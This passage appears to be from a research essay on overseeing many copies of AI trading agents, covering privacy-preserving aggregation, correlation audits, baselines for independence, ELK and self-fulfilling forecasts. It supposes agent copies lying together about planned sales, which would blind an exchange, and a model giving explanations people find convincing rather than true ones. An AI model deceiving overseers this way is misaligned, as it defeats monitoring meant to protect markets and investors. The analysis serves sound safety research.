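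In *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2011), Abbe, Khandani and Lo proposed this kind of calculation for banks and funds after the financial crisis. Similar methods can calculate averages and correlations. The paper suggests that a live index of hedging in stock futures could have given early warning of the 2010 flash crash. Khandani and Lo had earlier reconstructed the hedge fund losses of August 2007.

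An exact total can still give secrets away. If A and B share their figures with each other, they can subtract them from 400 and learn C's. Someone who knows what every client but one did can work out the last client's trade in the same way. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise to the total. It requires that, for every possible published result,

Pr(result with a client's data) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result without it),

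and the same with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε means more privacy. Suppose an exchange wants to publish how many clients' agents sold today. Adding noise with a typical size of about 14 (from what statisticians call a Laplace distribution) gives an ε of 0.1. No published number is then more than about 10.5% likelier if a given client sold than if that client did not. An error of 14 hardly matters in a count of 50,000 but makes a count of 20 useless. Publishing a new count every day also uses up privacy, because the values of ε can add up, so frequent reports need more noise.

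### Measuring correlation from a daily sum

Kohli, whose simulation found that shared risk rules cause market-wide selling, proposes using both techniques to monitor agents across companies. Each company would rescale every client's daily trade so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then add up its clients' results. Secure aggregation would combine the companies' sums into one total, S, with noise added. For N clients whose trades have an average correlation of ρ,

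average of S² = N + N(N − 1)ρ.

With 400 investors, the average of S² is 400 if they trade independently and 160,000 if they all trade in step. A supervisor who saw only S each day could therefore distinguish the two cases.

The noise matters little when there are enough clients. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting Kohli tried, the noise typically changed the estimated number of independent decision-makers by 0.2%. Kohli also tested a cap on agents' trading that switched on when the noisy total was high. With ten million clients, the cap worked as well as one based on the exact total, but with 100,000 clients and strict privacy, noise alone switched it on for nearly a quarter of all days.

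However, the correlation between agents' trades was a poor warning sign. Kohli created 240 simulated economies and tested which statistics from the first half of each predicted severe selling by agents in the second half. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, this correlation scored 0.01 and the concentration of AI providers scored −0.01. An index that combined the size of the agents' total trading with market volatility and the effect of trades on prices scored 0.56. Trades can be highly correlated but too small to matter, so a supervisor who published only their correlation could miss the danger. Pooled selection rates similarly hid adverse impact at individual employers.

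The index's score probably overstates how well it works, because Kohli built it from the same formula that moves prices in the simulation. Kohli's supervisor also receives only one total a day, while 50,000 copies could finish selling within minutes. More frequent reports would help, but they would add noise or reduce privacy.

### Testing copies before release

A developer can look for some of these problems before any client is exposed to them. The simplest test is a correlation audit, which gives a model the same input repeatedly and compares how often its answers agree with an independence baseline. If a model says yes with probability p, two independent answers agree with probability

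p² + (1 − p)².

In one task, Ezaki and colleagues wanted a third of the agents to take part. If each agent decided at random with that probability, two answers to the same prompt would match about 56% of the time. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same answer to a repeated prompt 91% to 96% of the time, because both usually took part when the identifier in the prompt was a low number.

Ezaki and colleagues used that rule to correctly predict a failure that no single answer would reveal. Many databases use identifiers that begin with the time of creation. Identifiers created today are all different, but as numbers they all fall very low in the possible range. When agents received these identifiers, Sol's agents chose to take part 95% of the time and Gemini's 93%, far above the target of one third. But the rule did not predict the results when the four agents in a group were numbered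 1 to 4. Sol's agents then took part in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of groups. Across the study, 21 of 89 predictions fixed in advance were wrong, so an audit is fairly reliable for the inputs it covers but risky to rely on for others.

Repeating a prompt can't show what happens when agents react to each other. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue for deliberately producing collective harms in a simulation. A researcher names a harm, writes interaction rules that might be enough to produce it, and runs a population of agents under those rules. If the harm appears, the researcher looks for a change that prevents it, then checks the simulation against data from deployed agents.

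In one example, agents chose which of 48 items in a news feed to endorse. The order changed every time, and some agents could see how many endorsements each item already had. Agents chose almost entirely from the first few items. Endorsements made a difference only among those top items, and having many endorsements had no more effect than having a few. If a platform shows every agent the same ranking, the agents will therefore probably endorse the same few items, and whoever controls the ranking can choose which ones. An agent that explained its choice honestly could mention the item's position, but not how many other agents had seen the same order.

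Small trials can sometimes predict what larger groups will do. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), how agents influenced one another in normal conditions predicted their average behaviour under a later attack, including in larger groups. The result covers one kind of task, and three other families of models gave answers that varied too little to test the method properly.

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, draw attention to the components around a model. They imagine an employee telling a workplace chatbot "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, another classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress. Different organisations run the components, so usually none of them can observe the whole chain. Neumann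 and Singh write about chains of different components, but their point also limits what tests of identical copies can show. Copies of a model might trade quite differently when a developer tests them without other components, but trade alike once a popular news service gives them all the same documents.

Researchers need to keep monitoring AI agents after release. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) proposes following groups of working agents over time, as epidemiologists followed smokers, to learn which conditions are associated with which behaviour.

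### Deciding what counts as independent

Every measure of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect anyway. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If they were independent on every question, they would agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, 68% of the time. But if both always get the easy half of the questions right, and each gets 60% of the harder half right, they will agree 76% of the time, even if their answers to the harder half are independent.

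*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) applied this correction to the test answers that Kim and colleagues had used to show that language models make similar mistakes. Allowing for the difficulty of each question removed much of the excess correlation and made it slightly negative for some pairs of models.

That doesn't prove the models are independent, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model shares a blind spot, the questions it affects just look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess correlation, but it appeared as they added other companies' models for comparison. They also prove that however strongly models agree, some hidden factor exists that would make them look independent. An analyst studying the 400 investors could remove all the correlation between them by inferring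 how bad each day's news was from how many instances sold.

The baseline should therefore depend on the harm being measured. A test for shared errors should adjust for news the copies had good reason to react to. But all their sales should count when testing whether the market can absorb them, because the price falls whether or not the copies had a good reason to sell.

Baselines can also contain mistakes. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measures how often models and people pick the same sentences from a document, and reports that its first two baselines were wrong. A check revealed the error when a selector that chose sentences at random seemed to agree with another method more than expected by chance.

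### Honest reports as data

Pooled logs show what instances did, but often not why they did it or what they plan to do next. Overseers could ask the instances and pool their answers, provided the instances answered honestly. For example, an exchange might ask every trading instance before the market opens whether it expects to sell. Secure aggregation could then total the answers in time to slow the sales, without any instance needing to know about the others.

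Dishonesty does more damage when answers are pooled than in a single conversation. Suppose 50,000 copies plan to sell, and each has a 20% chance of denying it. If they decide separately whether to lie, about 40,000 will admit it, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than 200. An exchange that knew the rate of lying could correct for it. But if the copies all lie on the same days, the total will be zero on one day in five, and the exchange will wrongly conclude that no sales are planned. A solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would remove this danger.

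Language models are unreliable at predicting their own behaviour, and copies can all make the same mistake even when they report their plans honestly. Their errors might then not cancel out, and a count of their plans could be consistently too high or too low. The exchange would have to compare the plans with actual sales before relying on them.

Adding more copies doesn't solve this. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) considers an agent and a reviewer that each miss a fault 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If a shared weakness makes them miss it together more often, one independent reviewer is better than any number of reviewers with that weakness. Gradient Institute therefore recommends treating unanimous agreement in an unclear case as a possible warning sign.

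The companies that supply the data also have to be honest. If broker B enters 20 instead of 200, the total falls from 400 to 220, and the method that keeps B's figure secret also hides the false entry. Abbe and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees truthful inputs and would rely on inspections and penalties. They also argue that companies would have little reason to lie, since nobody can see their individual figures. That seems too optimistic if the total has consequences. When a high total triggers a cap on trading, every company gains from reporting a low number.

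### Questioning a model that predicts the total

A developer could also train a separate model on pooled records to predict how many copies will sell in the next ten minutes, given the news and the instructions clients use. The number of sellers would affect this model's training score, so by the criteria in Christiano and colleagues' report, it could plausibly know about the aggregate effect. An ELK method could then look for that knowledge, which a single trading instance would lack.

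Overseers would need ELK to learn what the prediction leaves out. They could check the prediction itself by waiting ten minutes and counting the sales. The model might predict 40,000 sales because it has detected that one broker's standard instructions make copies misread a certain kind of report. If it outputs only the number, the overseers can prepare for the sales but can't fix the cause, which an honest explanation could help them find.

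That question would raise the usual difficulty of ELK, because the model might learn to give whatever explanation people find convincing. A model trained on one broker's records would also have little information about sales elsewhere, and a new release of the trading model could make what it had learned out of date.

### When a forecast changes what happens

Abbe and colleagues want the public to see totals, because they expect investors to take fewer risks when the total looks dangerous. But a forecast that changes behaviour may no longer be correct. Suppose a model expects 90% of the copies to sell, and the exchange announces this to all of them. If some copies hold back, fewer than 90% will sell. Say the share that actually sells is

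0.9 − 0.8 × (announced share).

If the forecaster announces that 90% of the copies will sell, only 18% do. If it announces 50%, then 50% sell, so a forecaster that understood how the copies react could still be truthful. But copies of one model may not react so smoothly. If they all hold back whenever the announced share is above 50% and all sell otherwise, no announcement can come true. The agents in Ezaki and colleagues' road experiment behaved somewhat like this when they all received the same warning and crowded onto the other road.

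In a run on a fund, more than one forecast can come true. In Anand and colleagues' mutual fund example, when each remaining dollar grows to $1.20, investors do best to withdraw if they believe a forecast that everyone else will withdraw, and to wait if they believe a forecast that nobody will. Either announcement would be honest and accurate, but the first would leave the investors poorer. Solving ELK would not settle which one the forecaster should make. Its overseers would have to compare what would happen after each possible announcement, then choose.

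They could avoid some of this by giving the forecast only to an exchange, which could limit sales without telling the traders why. But if the exchange steps in on every morning when the model predicts a crash, and this works, the records will contain many crash forecasts and no crashes. Retrained on those records without being told about the interventions, the model would learn that such mornings are safe. Even with the interventions included, the records could not show what would have happened if the exchange had done nothing. The exchange could find out by occasionally not stepping in, at the risk of a real crash. Otherwise it would have to ask the model with no way to check the answer, which is the problem ELK research is meant to address.
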